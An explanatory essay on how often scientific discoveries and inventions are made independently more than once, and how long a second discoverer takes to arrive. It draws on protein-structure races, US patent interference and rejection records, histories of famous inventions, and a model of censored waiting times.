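Most deposits also report when the scientists took their X-ray data. Hill and Stein used this date to find some of the teams that the definition excludes, those that had their data but had not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Among projects with usable dates, 1,778 lost at this earlier stage and 979 lost after depositing.

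These teams were one stage further back, and on average they released their structures 2.13 years after the winner, compared with 0.36 years for teams that had already deposited. If we weight the two averages by the number of teams, including these teams raises the average gap between rivals in the same archive from about four months to about eighteen.

The longer gaps, however, are not between independent discoveries, because the losing teams in these cases knew the answer while they were still working, and many used it. They were eight percentage points more likely than the other losing teams to use molecular replacement, a shortcut that starts from the known shape of a similar protein. They more often put several proteins into one paper, and in their titles they used "structure" less and words such as "function" or "mechanism" more. They also took 1.4 years longer to get from X-ray data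 to release than teams that had already deposited their structures.

The appendix contains a small model of why a beaten team may work longer instead of rushing. A scientist chooses how long to work, m, when the project's value is ln(1 + m) and each unit of time takes effort worth 0.5. The best choice is m = 1. If a rival publishes at the very start, the credit for the project shrinks as e^(−0.1m). If the remaining work takes as much effort as before, the scientist should stop earlier, at about 0.70. If the rival's paper makes the work easier and halves the effort to 0.25 per unit of time, the scientist should continue until about 1.58 and produce something larger. If the work takes too much effort, it is best to give up, and a team that gives up before depositing a paper leaves no trace in the archive.

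We can use these figures to guess how far behind the unfinished teams would have been if nobody had beaten them. If losing the race caused the whole 1.4-year delay, they would otherwise have released their structures about nine months after the winner. But teams that were still unfinished when a rival published are also likely to be slower, and some would have needed the extra time anyway. If losing caused none of the delay, they would have finished about 2.1 years behind, or later still without the winner's structure to help them. This range is wide, and it leaves out teams that abandoned the protein or hadn't yet taken any data, but it is still a better guide than four months to how far behind a competitor can be while already working on the same protein.

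Counting the unfinished teams would also raise the share of projects scooped by rivals from 2.5% to about 7%. This assumes that unfinished teams outnumber late losers by the same ratio across all projects as among those with usable dates, which would mean there were about 3,000 of them. The figure is rough, since some of these teams were surely working on a related protein and not on the winner's.

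In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked scientists about competition, and nearly two-thirds said they had been scooped at least once in their careers. If the chance of being scooped is 2.5% per project, a scientist would need about 42 projects to have a two-thirds chance of being scooped at least once. At 7% it takes about 15, which is much easier to believe of an ordinary career. The survey covered whole careers rather than dates, so it provides no gaps. It also leaves out discoveries that someone else would have made ten years later, because scientists notice they have been scooped only when the rival's paper appears while they are working on the problem or about to publish.

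### Twin papers in other fields

Most sciences have no archive of hidden results, so anyone looking for independent discoveries there has to start from published papers. Later authors tend to cite two papers together if both report the same finding at about the same time. In *Idea Twins*, the management scholar Michaël Bikard (2020) therefore searched for papers on similar subjects that came out close together and were frequently cited as a pair. He found 10,927 pairs.

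The method works in any field and relies on the judgment of scientists who know the subject. But it excludes long gaps, because the papers must have appeared at around the same time, and many moderately long ones, because the papers must also share their citations. In the protein races, losers whose structure came out within a month of the winner's received as many citations as the winner, while those eight months behind received about half as many. Hill and Stein point out that the method misses losers whom later authors seldom mention, as well as every project that researchers abandoned. Bikard wanted to compare what happened to the same idea in two different places, and close twins are best for that. But we can't use them to estimate how long a second team would usually have taken, because the method leaves out the slow teams.

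Painter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Simultaneous Innovations in Evolutionary Medicine*, looked for new keywords that appeared in the field's papers and stayed in use. They checked citations and shared authors, and judged that 19 of 22 simultaneous innovations were independent. Two teams can adopt the same new word for different reasons, so a shared keyword is weaker evidence of a shared discovery than a protein's shape. The papers run only from 2007 to 2011, so the study could not have counted an idea that came back after six years.

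Authorship needs checking too. In a 2025 study, 64 of the 80 papers that the researchers checked were simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had published twice, which leaves only 34. Dates and citations alone can't distinguish a team that splits one result between two journals from a pair of rivals, and the gap between that team's papers would be short for reasons unrelated to competition. Hill and Stein's rule against shared names removes most such cases from the protein data, but an estimate from twin papers without such a rule may include many false rivals.

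### Important problems attract more rivals

Whether an idea has a second discoverer close behind should depend on how many people want it. Hill and Stein's companion study measures this for proteins. To estimate how important a protein looked before anyone solved its structure, they predicted the structure's citations from facts that scientists could see in advance, such as the protein's type, source organism and gene, and how many papers had already discussed it. They didn't use actual citations because those could be a result of the race itself. They call the prediction the protein's *potential*. This rough measure accounts for about 18% of the variation in actual citations.

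Their model of a scientist's choice explains why potential should matter. Someone who spends time m on a project expects a payoff of

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂].

P is the project's potential, and Q(m) is the quality of the work, which improves with time. e^(−rm) lowers the value of later rewards. The bracket is the expected share of the credit, where π is the chance of finishing first and θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares that go to the first and second team. Spending longer also makes it more likely that a rival finishes first. When P is high, more people try to enter and everyone's risk of losing rises, so each does best to stop sooner.

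The data agree with most of this. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th.

- The high-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, against a base of about 6%, so the chance was more than 60% higher.
- Teams finished them more than two months faster, measured from X-ray data to deposit, when the average project took about 21 months.
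- The finished structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse on a combined index of quality.

The effect on speed is the least certain of the three. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same senior scientist, the effect shrank to about six weeks and was no longer statistically significant. The measured time also starts only when a team has its X-ray data, so it leaves out growing usable protein crystals, which can take longer than all the other steps.

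The link between importance and races is firmer, but part of it could come from how races are defined in the archive data. Highly ranked journals take about 120 days to accept a paper and lower-ranked ones about 90, so a structure headed for a top journal stays hidden longer and rivals have more time to deposit theirs. If every high-potential protein went to a slow journal and every low-potential one to a fast journal, the delay alone would raise the chance of a race from 6% to 8%, about half of the observed increase. Authors don't sort themselves that neatly, so the true contribution must be smaller. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that doesn't depend on the archive. They randomly varied how promising a hypothetical project seemed to researchers from several sciences, and the researchers expected more competition for the promising ones.

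If we take the figures at face value, the proteins that look most important have about 1.6 times as many close rivals as those that look least important. This difference is modest: if rivals arrived at a steady rate, it would shorten a ten-year wait for a rival to about six years. Even among the proteins with the highest potential, nearly nine in ten had no rival who finished in time to make a race.

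The measure also covers only importance that people can see beforehand. Hill and Stein mention the coronavirus that causes COVID-19, whose proteins suddenly interested many laboratories in 2020. The paper on the first structure of its spike protein has more than 10,000 citations, and everyone in the field could tell in advance that the structure would be in demand. The protein data therefore cannot test Clancy's point about ideas whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect.

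## Repeated invention in patent records

Patent offices, like the protein archive, hold finished work that outsiders cannot see yet. An office keeps an application secret for a time, so anyone who files for the same invention during that period cannot have copied it from the application. Patents also cover nearly every technology, so researchers should be able to use them to measure how often people repeat each other's inventions outside structural biology. Estimates of the share of inventions that are repeated range from 0.02% to 14%, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

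### Interferences

Until 16 March 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, while nearly every other country gave it to the first to file. When two applicants claimed the same invention at roughly the same time, the US patent office held a proceeding called an *interference* to determine who had invented it first. *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers* (Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds, 2020) explains that judges asked when each party had the idea (conception) and when each first put it into a working form (reduction to practice). The parties submitted dated laboratory notebooks and testimony from colleagues as evidence. The party with the earlier filing date was the senior party, and the other, the junior party, had to prove that it had invented first.

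Alexander Graham Bell's application for the telephone reached the patent office on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray's filing. Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's work, fought Bell's company until 1879 at a cost of millions of dollars, according to (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike*, which reprints parts of an essay by the engineer Brian Potter. Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several messages at once along one telegraph wire, and both had read about Philipp Reis, a German physicist who nearly built a working telephone in the early 1860s.

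The famous gap of a few hours between Bell and Gray is only the time between their filings, since neither man had a working telephone that day. Gray had filed a caveat, a notice that he was still working on an invention, and Bell did not transmit intelligible speech until 10 March.

### The time between rival inventors

Patent interference files are among the few records with separate dates for the idea, the working form and the application. In one case, three employees of the drug company Allergan and an independent inventor, Larry Blake, both found that an electrical discharge helps the struts of an artificial eye lens stick to the lens. The Allergan team had the idea in 1985, about two years before Blake, who had it in August 1987 and got it working that same month. The Allergan team got it working four months later, in December. Blake won the case because the Allergan team could not show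 that it had worked on the invention steadily that autumn.

It is also doubtful that Blake worked independently. He consulted for Allergan on a different project from June 1986 to April 1987, and an employee testified that the research department had no secrets at the time. If he picked up the idea there, it could have taken much longer than two years for someone else to have it without Allergan's team.

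In another dispute, over a canapé maker, Lutzker had a working device in early 1976 but did not apply for a patent until late 1980. Plet had hers working by early 1980 and applied on 3 March that year. The inventions were about four years apart, but the applications were less than a year apart. The patent office gave priority to Plet because Lutzker had kept his invention to himself for so long.

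Conception dates are available only for individual cases, so figures covering many cases use filing dates. In *An Empirical Investigation of Patent Races*, Cohen and Ishii (2005) randomly sampled half of the interferences declared between 1988 and 1994. In the 536 cases they could use, the junior party filed an average of 0.94 years after the senior party, and the longest gap was almost ten and a half years. The standard deviation was 1.16 years, larger than the average. Since no gap can be below zero, most gaps were probably well under a year, with a few very long ones raising the average.

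That average is more than two and a half times the 0.36 years between rival protein structures. Until 2000 the patent office usually kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which could take years, whereas the protein archive withholds a structure for about six months. The comparison is loose because the two records define a rival differently, but the recorded gaps are longer where secrecy lasted longer.

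The rules also excluded long gaps. Cohen and Ishii say that a junior party lost the right to an interference if it filed more than a year after the senior party's patent came out. Ganguli and colleagues describe a stricter limit of three months between two pending applications. If the average gap was eleven months, the office cannot have enforced that limit consistently, so three months was probably the point after which the later applicant had to produce extra evidence.

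Filing dates depend on business strategy as well as on research. In their later paper, Cohen and Ishii (2006), in *Competition, innovation and racing for priority*, modelled an established firm that would rather delay a new product because it would take sales from the old one. If the firm's preferred filing date is t\* and its rival files earlier, at t_C, the firm files at

θt\* + (1 − θ)t_C,

where θ is between 0 and 1. A lower θ means that the firm hurries more. Their results imply a θ of about 0.41, so a firm that meant to file twelve months after its rival would file after about five. The recorded gap would then be less than half of what it would have been without the race. The evidence is weak, however. The difference between established and other firms was only borderline significant (p = 0.08), and a firm could react only if it had somehow heard of a filing that the office was keeping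 secret.

The applicant who filed first won 59% of the cases, and the one who filed second won 28%. In the rest, either both parties or neither got the invention. Lemley and Chien (2003), in *Are the U.S. Patent Priority Rules Really Necessary?*, likewise concluded that awarding patents to the first to file would have changed the outcome of a significant number of cases. Filing order is therefore a poor guide to who invented first, and the gap between filings is a poor measure of the time between the inventions.

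### How rare interferences are

Ganguli and colleagues collected 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compared them with the 6.3 million patent applications that he says succeeded between 1996 and 2012. Assuming for the sake of argument that every decision involved a true multiple, he got a rate of 0.02%. Cohen and Ishii estimated that 0.63% of successful applications ended up in an interference, about thirty times Clancy's figure.

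Most of the difference comes from how they counted. Cohen and Ishii counted applications, and an interference involves slightly more than two of them, while Clancy counted cases. Clancy's 6.3 million is also equivalent to 370,000 successful applications a year, four to five times as many as Cohen and Ishii found for the late 1980s. That is too high, probably because it includes applications that failed. The rest of the difference comes from the number of cases, which was about 240 a year in Cohen and Ishii's period and 78 a year in the later database. Interferences do seem to have become rarer in the late 1990s, but Kingston (2004), in *Light on simultaneous invention from US Patent Office "Interference" records*, still put them at about 200 a year, so the later database may well be missing some.

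The 0.63% is the better estimate, and it hides large differences between fields.

| Field | Interferences per 1,000 successful applications |
|---|---|
| Biotechnology | 50 |
| Other drugs | 20 |
| Medical equipment | 12 |
| Chemicals | 9 |
| Mechanical | 4 |
| Electrical | 3 |
| Computers and communications | 3 |
| All fields | 6 |

Firms duplicate each other's work more often where a patent gives strong protection, as it does for a chemical formula. Cohen and Ishii argue that this happens because firms race for a valuable and well-defined prize, and that pure chance would produce about the same rate everywhere. The 5% rate for biotechnology matches the share of protein projects that had a rival, although the two figures use quite different tests of what counts as a rival.

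The rivals in these cases were rarely lone inventors. The median company in Cohen and Ishii's sample had 110 patents, compared with one for the median patent-holding organization overall. Kingston examined several hundred files with foreign parties and found that simultaneous invention seldom came from spontaneous insight. The firms were mostly among the largest in their industries, and a common stimulus, such as an academic talk at a specialist conference, had often prompted their work. Ganguli and colleagues found that rival inventors were 1.4 to 4 times as likely as similar inventors not in dispute to live in the same area.

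Teams that start from the same conference talk will tend to finish close together, so a short gap between them partly reflects their common starting point. Without either team, the wait for the invention would depend on how many other people in the audience took up the problem. Only 28 of the 1,329 cases in the patent records had more than two parties, which suggests that there were often few others.

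### Rejections for lack of novelty

A second inventor who had clearly come later had nothing to gain from an interference, and the examiner rejected the application because the invention was no longer new. The law professors Christopher Cotropia and David Schwartz studied 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007 and found that examiners had used about 14% of them to reject, for lack of novelty, applications filed between 2008 and 2017.

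Clancy whittles this 14% down to a rate of reinvention.

1. A rejection often concerns only some of the claims in an application. Applicants also have good reason to claim too much at first and retreat later, so many rejections involve only a partial overlap.
2. To find out how many rejections were fatal, he used a study by Frakes and Wasserman (2014) of 1.4 million applications filed after March 2001. Examiners rejected 56% of them for lack of novelty at some point, and 32% never became patents.
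3. He then assumed that all the failed applications had failed for lack of novelty. On that assumption, 32/56, or 57%, of the novelty rejections were fatal.
4. If 57% of the rejections were fatal, 57% of the 14%, or 8%, of patents were reinvented within the decade.

At 8% a decade, or about 0.8% a year, the chance of reinvention would take more than eighty years to reach one half. Even at the full 14%, it would take about 46 years.

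Clancy calls the 8% an upper limit because applications also fail for other reasons, such as being too obvious, but it could be too low even if every other step were right. The 57% is a share of applications, while the 14% is a share of patents, and examiners probably used many patents more than once. If they used a patent against two applications, each with an independent 57% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed was 1 − 0.43², or 82%.

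The figure also leaves out anyone who gave up after finding the earlier patent in a search, and it counts imitators as reinventors. Clancy hesitates to rely on it heavily.

A patent issued in 1999 had already been public for about nine years when the first of these applications was filed, so the record omits any rival who filed during those years. The record therefore covers some gaps of ten or fifteen years, which interferences rarely do, but anyone could have read the patent in the meantime.

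Cotropia and Schwartz (2025) found in the published version of their study, *Patents Used in Patent Office Rejections as Indicators of Value*, that patents examiners used to reject applications were more valuable than others. Their owners were more likely to renew them and to sue over them. Valuable patents may attract more rivals, as promising proteins do, but they may also attract more imitators.

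### What inventors did not know

Some people repeat an invention because the first patent application is still secret. Since 2000, the US patent office has published most applications 18 months after filing instead of waiting until it grants a patent. Lück and colleagues (2020), as reported by Clancy, compared applicants just before and just after the change. Earlier publication reduced the number of later applications that conflicted with a pending one by 5 to 15%.

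Clancy concludes that in the other 85 to 95% of cases, the later applicant's problem was not simply that the first application was secret. But the reform could not have helped most of those applicants.

Anyone who filed within 18 months of the first applicant still could not see the earlier application. If the gaps between rival filings follow an exponential distribution with Cohen and Ishii's average of 0.94 years, the share longer than 18 months is e^(−1.5/0.94), or about 20%. If the conflicts that Lück and colleagues counted were spread out the same way, early publication could have prevented at most a fifth of them. The 5 to 15% it did prevent is between a quarter and three quarters of that fifth. The calculation is crude, because interferences are a special kind of conflict, but it suggests that ignorance of earlier work matters more than the 5 to 15% implies. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu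 (2018), in *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers*, also found that publishing patents reduces the overlap between technologies.

The economist Neil Thompson and his colleague Jeffrey Kuhn found races between inventors by looking for companies that filed for the same invention while the patent office was still keeping the first application secret, a method Thompson described in IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020). Thompson and Kuhn explained in a 2017 draft that the loser of a patent race gets no patent, so nobody can see who lost. But the loser does leave a rejected application. They converted about ten million patent office documents from 1998 to 2012 into text and searched them for decisions about novelty. In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (2019), they estimated that about 10% of patents were in races.

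That is sixteen times the interference rate, and the ranking of fields is reversed. Thompson and Kuhn found the most races in computers and communications and the fewest in biotechnology. The most likely reason is that a novelty rejection needs only one overlapping claim. Software patents often have broad claims in crowded areas, so they overlap easily. A biotechnology patent may claim one particular molecule, so two applications overlap less often, but when they do, the applicants have probably made the same thing and have enough money at stake to fight over it. Which field has the most rivals therefore depends on how similar two inventions must be to count as the same.

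### Famous inventions and ordinary patents

By contrast, Potter's 2025 essay, *How Common is Multiple Invention?*, reviews the history of important inventions and concludes that multiple invention was "extremely common". Edison and Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented a jet engine in the 1930s. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that separate teams arrive at most inventions at nearly the same time, and that patent law should pay much more attention to this.

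Potter thinks repeated invention happens because the ideas behind inventions are often fairly obvious. Once people understood electricity, many of them thought of using it to send signals, drive machines or make light. Serious problems, such as lamps that set off explosions in mines, also attracted many people, who all had the same materials and techniques to work with.

Both findings can be true, because Potter and Lemley look at inventions that became important, while the patent studies cover patents of every kind. If important inventions are rare, many of them can have a second inventor without raising the average much. As a made-up example, suppose that one patent in a thousand is a major invention, and that half of the major inventions have a second inventor, against 0.5% of the rest. Among a million patents, 500 major inventions and about 5,000 others would then have a second inventor,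 or 0.55% of the total, which is close to Cohen and Ishii's rate.

Importance is only part of the explanation, though. Historians often count different designs as one invention, as Ogburn and Thomas did with typewriters, while an interference required the same claim. Historians also allow years between the inventors, and they search harder for the rivals of a famous inventor than for the rivals of someone who improved a valve. The 1922 list also has more rivals per invention, with three or more discoverers in 39% of its entries, compared with 2% of the interference cases.

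Lemley accepts that some inventions are singletons and says they often come from accidents or experimental errors. This fits Clancy's point about ideas whose importance nobody could foresee.

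## Why recorded gaps are short, and how to estimate the wait

Rival teams in the protein archive released their structures about four months apart, and rival patent applicants filed about eleven months apart. Yet 93% of new proteins and more than 99% of patents had no such rival. A simple model shows how long the wait for an independent discovery can be even when recorded gaps are this short.

### A model with a single rate

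Suppose a team finishes a discovery and keeps it private for a window of w years. Other people make the same discovery at a steady rediscovery rate of r per year, and they hear nothing of the first team until the window closes. The chance that nobody else has made it after t years is then e^(−rt), and the average wait for the next discoverer is 1/r. A discovery becomes a multiple if someone else makes it within the window, so the share of multiples is

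p = 1 − e^(−rw).

The average recorded gap, G, takes one more step. With probability p, a rival arrives within the window, after G years on average. With probability 1 − p, nobody does, and because the rate is steady, the average further wait from that point is still 1/r. The overall average combines the two:

1/r = pG + (1 − p)(w + 1/r).

Solving for G gives

G = 1/r − w(1 − p)/p = 1/r − w/(e^(rw) − 1).

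When r is small, G is close to w/2. A rival who arrives during a short window is about equally likely to arrive at any point in it, so the average falls near the middle.

With a window of half a year, if 3% of discoveries are multiples, r is −ln(0.97)/0.5, or about 0.061 a year. The recorded gap then averages 3.0 months and the wait averages 16 years. If 50% are multiples, r is about 1.39 a year, the recorded gap averages 2.7 months, and the wait averages about 9 months. The first wait is 23 times as long as the second, but the average recorded gaps differ by only ten days.

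| Share of multiples | Average recorded gap | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 months | 50 years |
| 3% | 3.0 months | 16 years |
| 10% | 2.9 months | 4.7 years |
| 50% | 2.7 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 1.9 months | 2.6 months |

So we have to estimate the wait from the share of multiples, because the length of the gaps gives almost no information about it. We would need more than 8,000 recorded gaps to distinguish a field with 3% multiples from one with 10% by the gaps alone, and we would have to know the window to within about two days.

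The singletons matter because each one is a stretch of time in which no rival appeared. Suppose 100 discoveries each have a half-year window, and three of them are multiples. The 97 singletons add up to 48.5 years without a rival, and the three multiples add another nine months. Three rivals in about 49 years is one every 16 years. Averaging only the three gaps gives three months, because it leaves out the 48.5 years from the singletons.

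The list of three gaps is a truncated sample. The full set of 100 is *censored*, meaning that we know about every discovery, but for most of them we know only that the wait was longer than half a year. Epidemiologists face truncation when they estimate incubation periods during an outbreak, because they can count only people who already have symptoms and so miss recent infections that are slow to show. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate for early COVID-19 that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction. Without the correction, ten days of quarantine would have seemed enough to catch 99% of cases, when it took fourteen.

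That correction raised the average by a third. In the 3% case above, the true average is 66 times the recorded one. We can't infer a difference that large from the shape of the recorded gaps, so the estimate has to come from counting singletons.

In the protein archive, about 7% of first structures had a rival, and structures stayed hidden for 6.5 months on average. This implies a rediscovery rate of about 0.13 a year and a wait of about seven and a half years, much longer than the field's average recorded gap of four months.

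The model assumes that we know the window, that the rate is constant, that all ideas have the same rate, and that rivals have no warning of each other. None of these assumptions is quite true.

### The length of the window

Clancy estimates that 54 to 67% of dropped ideas are still missing after twenty years, using essentially the same calculation with a window of one year. Clancy adds that a year may be too short for a research project. If projects take two years and rivals scoop the same 2 to 3% of them, the yearly chance of being scooped halves, and 74 to 82% of dropped ideas are still missing after twenty years. The same share of multiples can therefore imply very different waits, depending on the length of the window.

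| Window in which 3% of discoveries gain a rival | Average wait | Still missing after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 16 years | 30% |
| One year | 33 years | 54% |
| Two years | 66 years | 74% |

The right window is the period the share covers. In Hagstrom's 1966 survey, 1.2% of scientists said that someone had already anticipated their current project. Clancy assumes that people are halfway through a project on average, so the risk over a whole project is about 2.5% and the window is the project's length, probably a year or more. Hill and Stein's share for the protein archive covers only the months between deposit and release. Clancy treats 2.9% of proteins as close to Hagstrom's adjusted figure, but the same percentage in half the time means twice the rate. If the protein figures are typical of science, Clancy's waits are about twice as long as they should be.

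The window is hardest to estimate for famous inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter examined about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one, and for 72 (38% of the total), more than one had succeeded or come close. Some of these efforts were many years apart. When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, it found that Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent in 1926 for a similar device, which he probably never built. If inventors were typically unaware of each other's work for two years, a 38% share implies an average wait of about four years. If they were unaware for twenty, it implies about 42. Potter tried to establish whether the efforts were independent, but not how long each inventor remained unaware of the others, so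 we can't convert the 38% into a wait.

Windows also vary in length between discoveries, and more rivals fall in the long ones. Suppose that half the windows in a field last three months and half last ten. The average gap is then 4.2 months, not 3.25 (half the average window of 6.5 months), because 10 of every 13 rivals fall in the ten-month windows. Uneven windows may partly explain why the protein races have gaps of more than four months. They have little effect on the estimate of the wait, which depends only on the average window as long as rivals are rare.

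### Rates that change

In the 3% case, we draw a conclusion about sixteen years from half a year of observation. That conclusion depends on the rate staying constant throughout, which the record cannot confirm.

Suppose the rate starts at 0.061 a year. If it stays constant, the chance that someone has made the discovery reaches 50% after about eleven years. If the rate doubles every five years, because the necessary tools get cheaper and more people learn to use them, the chance reaches 50% after about seven years. If the rate halves every five years because the field moves on, there is a 64% chance that nobody ever makes the discovery. In all three cases, about 3% of discoveries gain a rival in the first half-year, and the average recorded gap is about three months.

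The rate seems especially likely to fall when one event has set several teams to work, as the conference talks behind many patent disputes did. Most people who are going to act on a talk do so within a year or two, so a share of multiples measured in that period would make the wait look too short. For an idea ahead of its time, an early measurement would make the wait look too long. The two decades between Lilienfeld and Bell Labs fit this pattern, since Potter thinks the materials of the 1920s almost certainly ruled out a working transistor.

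### Crowded and neglected ideas

Some ideas attract far more researchers than others. Clancy reports that in the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. The long tails that Li and colleagues found in four sets of multiples also suggest that ideas are rediscovered at different rates.

A single average is misleading when a field mixes crowded and neglected ideas. Suppose 4% of the ideas are crowded, with a 50% chance of a rival within half a year, and the other 96% are neglected, with a 1% chance. About 3% of all ideas then have a rival within half a year, as in the first worked case.

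| | Chance of a rival within half a year | Average wait | Still missing after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded ideas (4%) | 50% | 9 months | almost none |
| Neglected ideas (96%) | 1% | 50 years | 67% |
| All ideas together | 3% | 48 years | 64% |
| One rate fitted to the 3% | 3% | 16 years | 30% |

The fitted wait of 16 years is wrong for every idea in the field. It is more than twenty times too long for the crowded ideas and three times too short for the neglected ones. It is also three times too short for the average over all ideas, because fitting a single rate to the share of multiples always underestimates the average wait when rates vary between ideas.

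The crowded ideas are 4% of the total but account for two thirds of the multiples. Someone who learns about a field from its famous multiples therefore learns mostly about its crowded ideas, and will expect second discoverers to arrive much sooner than they usually do.

Mixing also produces a rate that seems to change when no idea's rate does. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, worked this out for populations whose members die or leave. They gave the example of released convicts, who are less and less likely to reoffend as time passes. This could happen because each person gradually reforms. It could also happen if some are incorrigible and others have already reformed, each with a constant risk, because the incorrigible soon go back to prison and leave the reformed behind. If π is the share of the high-risk group among those who remain, the rate for the whole population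 is

π × r₁ + (1 − π) × r₂,

and π shrinks as the high-risk members drop out.

In the two-group example, the overall rediscovery rate starts at about 7.5% a year. It falls to 4.8% after six months without a rival and 2.1% after three years, close to the rate for neglected ideas alone. So a singleton that has gone some time without a rival probably has a longer wait ahead than the average idea had at the start. Vaupel and Yashin give a similar example from oil exploration. Geologists tend to find the largest and easiest fields first, so the effort needed per barrel can rise even while they get better at their work. Similarly, a science could seem to be running out of rivals when researchers have only solved its popular problems.

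One remedy is to sort ideas into similar groups and estimate a discovery rate for each. Hill and Stein's prediction of a protein's importance does some of this. But ideas within a group still differ in ways nobody has measured, so the estimated wait will be somewhat too short for the average idea in the group.

### Rivals who hear and rivals who quit

Scientists often know what their colleagues are working on. Hill and Stein describe an honour system among the small community of early crystallographers, who did not take up a project once they knew that a colleague had started it. The custom broke down as the field grew and became more competitive. While it lasted, a protein that ten laboratories could have solved might have had only one team working on it. An estimate of the wait based on data from that period would be too long, because the other nine could have started if the first had never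 claimed the protein.

News of a competitor's progress can also make a rival hurry. If a team finishes within the window because of such news, when it would otherwise have taken another year, it adds a multiple to the count and makes the estimated wait too short. Deterrence seems likely to matter more in small fields where people know each other, and hurrying in fields with large rewards for coming first.

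Teams that give up are the other hidden group, and whether they distort the estimate depends on when they give up. A team that was two years from finishing when it read the winner's paper and stopped would not have finished within the window, so its absence doesn't change the share of multiples. A team that finished within the window but never published its result should count, but in most fields it leaves no trace. If half of all finished rivals go unpublished, a true share of 6% will look like 3%, and an eight-year wait will look like a sixteen-year one.

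In structural biology this loss is small, because the archive keeps the deposit even if no paper follows. Few teams there seem to give up after finishing a project. Hill and Stein found that 88% of winning projects led to a publication and that losing lowered the chance by only 2.6 percentage points. Teams may give up more often where a finished project still needs a lot of work to become a paper. Surveys like Hagstrom's also avoid the problem, because scientists can remember being scooped on work they never published.

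The teams still working when the winner published could show us what happens after the window closes, but a rough calculation suggests that about 1,400 of them are missing from the archive. Among projects with usable dates, 979 teams lost after depositing their structures, within windows that averaged 6.5 months, so about 150 rivals finished each month. If rivals had kept finishing at that pace, and each had needed the average 21 months between taking X-ray data and depositing a structure, about 3,200 teams would have had data in hand when the winners published, but the archive has 1,778.

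The other 1,400 teams may have given up, which would be more than two in five. They may never have existed, if the rate at which rivals appear falls after the first months. Or the surviving teams may have been faster than average, because if a project takes twelve months, the expected number is only 1,800 and no teams are missing. The archive doesn't show which explanation is right, so an estimate of the wait based only on the surviving teams would mix how fast rivals work with how easily they give up.

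Records also leave out failed attempts, so we can rarely tell how quickly a typical team succeeds. Merton would have needed to know this to say how many scientists a problem requires. In the model, if one team succeeds at rate a, then n teams together succeed at rate n × a, so doubling the number of teams halves the wait. For a discovery with a 16-year wait, a 90% chance of success within five years would require 7.6 times as many equally good teams.

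Potter's list includes some failed attempts. Several people, including Wilhelm Ostwald, tried to make ammonia from its elements using high pressure and metal catalysts, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. Counting Ostwald as a rival who would soon have succeeded makes the estimated wait too short, while ignoring him leaves out evidence that others were pursuing the right approach.

### Ideas that look important beforehand

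More people look for an idea if it seems important before anyone has it. Clancy therefore expects such ideas to have back-up discoverers, but expects few for ideas whose importance people recognise only afterwards. On this view, the main lines of science and technology would have developed much the same without any particular person, though most of the details would have been different.

There is good evidence that important discoveries have more rivals. Clancy notes that papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others, and that the more highly cited scientists in Hagstrom's survey were more likely to have been anticipated. But citations come after publication, so neither comparison separates the importance people foresaw from the importance they discovered later. Hill and Stein's predictions do separate them, and the chance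 of a race was about 1.6 times as high for the proteins predicted to be more important. Clancy supposes a rate of 10% a year for important ideas to show how much the answer would change. That is three to five times the ordinary rate, a larger difference than the protein races show.

Potter doubts that unforeseen ideas are as fragile as Clancy suggests. The list of major inventions includes some whose value was plain at the time, like the miner's safety lamp, and some that people valued only later, like electrical induction. The overall share of multiples is still high. Potter admits this is weak evidence unless someone sorts the inventions into the two kinds, which would be very difficult.

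It is weaker than that, because a high average is compatible with a large difference between foreseen and unforeseen inventions. If 70% of the inventions were foreseen, and half of those had a second successful inventor but only a tenth of the unforeseen ones did, the overall share would be 38%, which is what Potter found. The list also contains only inventions that somebody made. If an unforeseen idea has a wait of fifty years and the one person who might have had it worked on something else, it is missing from Potter's list and any other record of discovery, so we are least likely to count the ideas with the longest waits.

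## Evidence from secrecy, closed borders and late inventions

People usually stop searching for a discovery once it is published, so a long gap between independent discoveries can appear only where the first discoverer kept it secret or news of it couldn't reach other researchers. Intelligence agencies keep discoveries secret, and governments hostile to each other have sometimes kept their scientists apart for decades.

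### Public-key cryptography

Ordinary encryption requires the sender and the recipient to share a secret key. By the 1960s the armed forces needed so many keys that they were hard to manage, but everyone thought it obvious that secret messages were impossible without a shared key. Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, describes how he changed his mind while working at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report proposing that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver, knowing the noise, could subtract it, and the sender needed no secret. Ellis reasoned that written messages could work the same way if the recipient took part in the encryption. In January 1970 he proved that this was possible in principle, using lookup tables too large for anyone to build.

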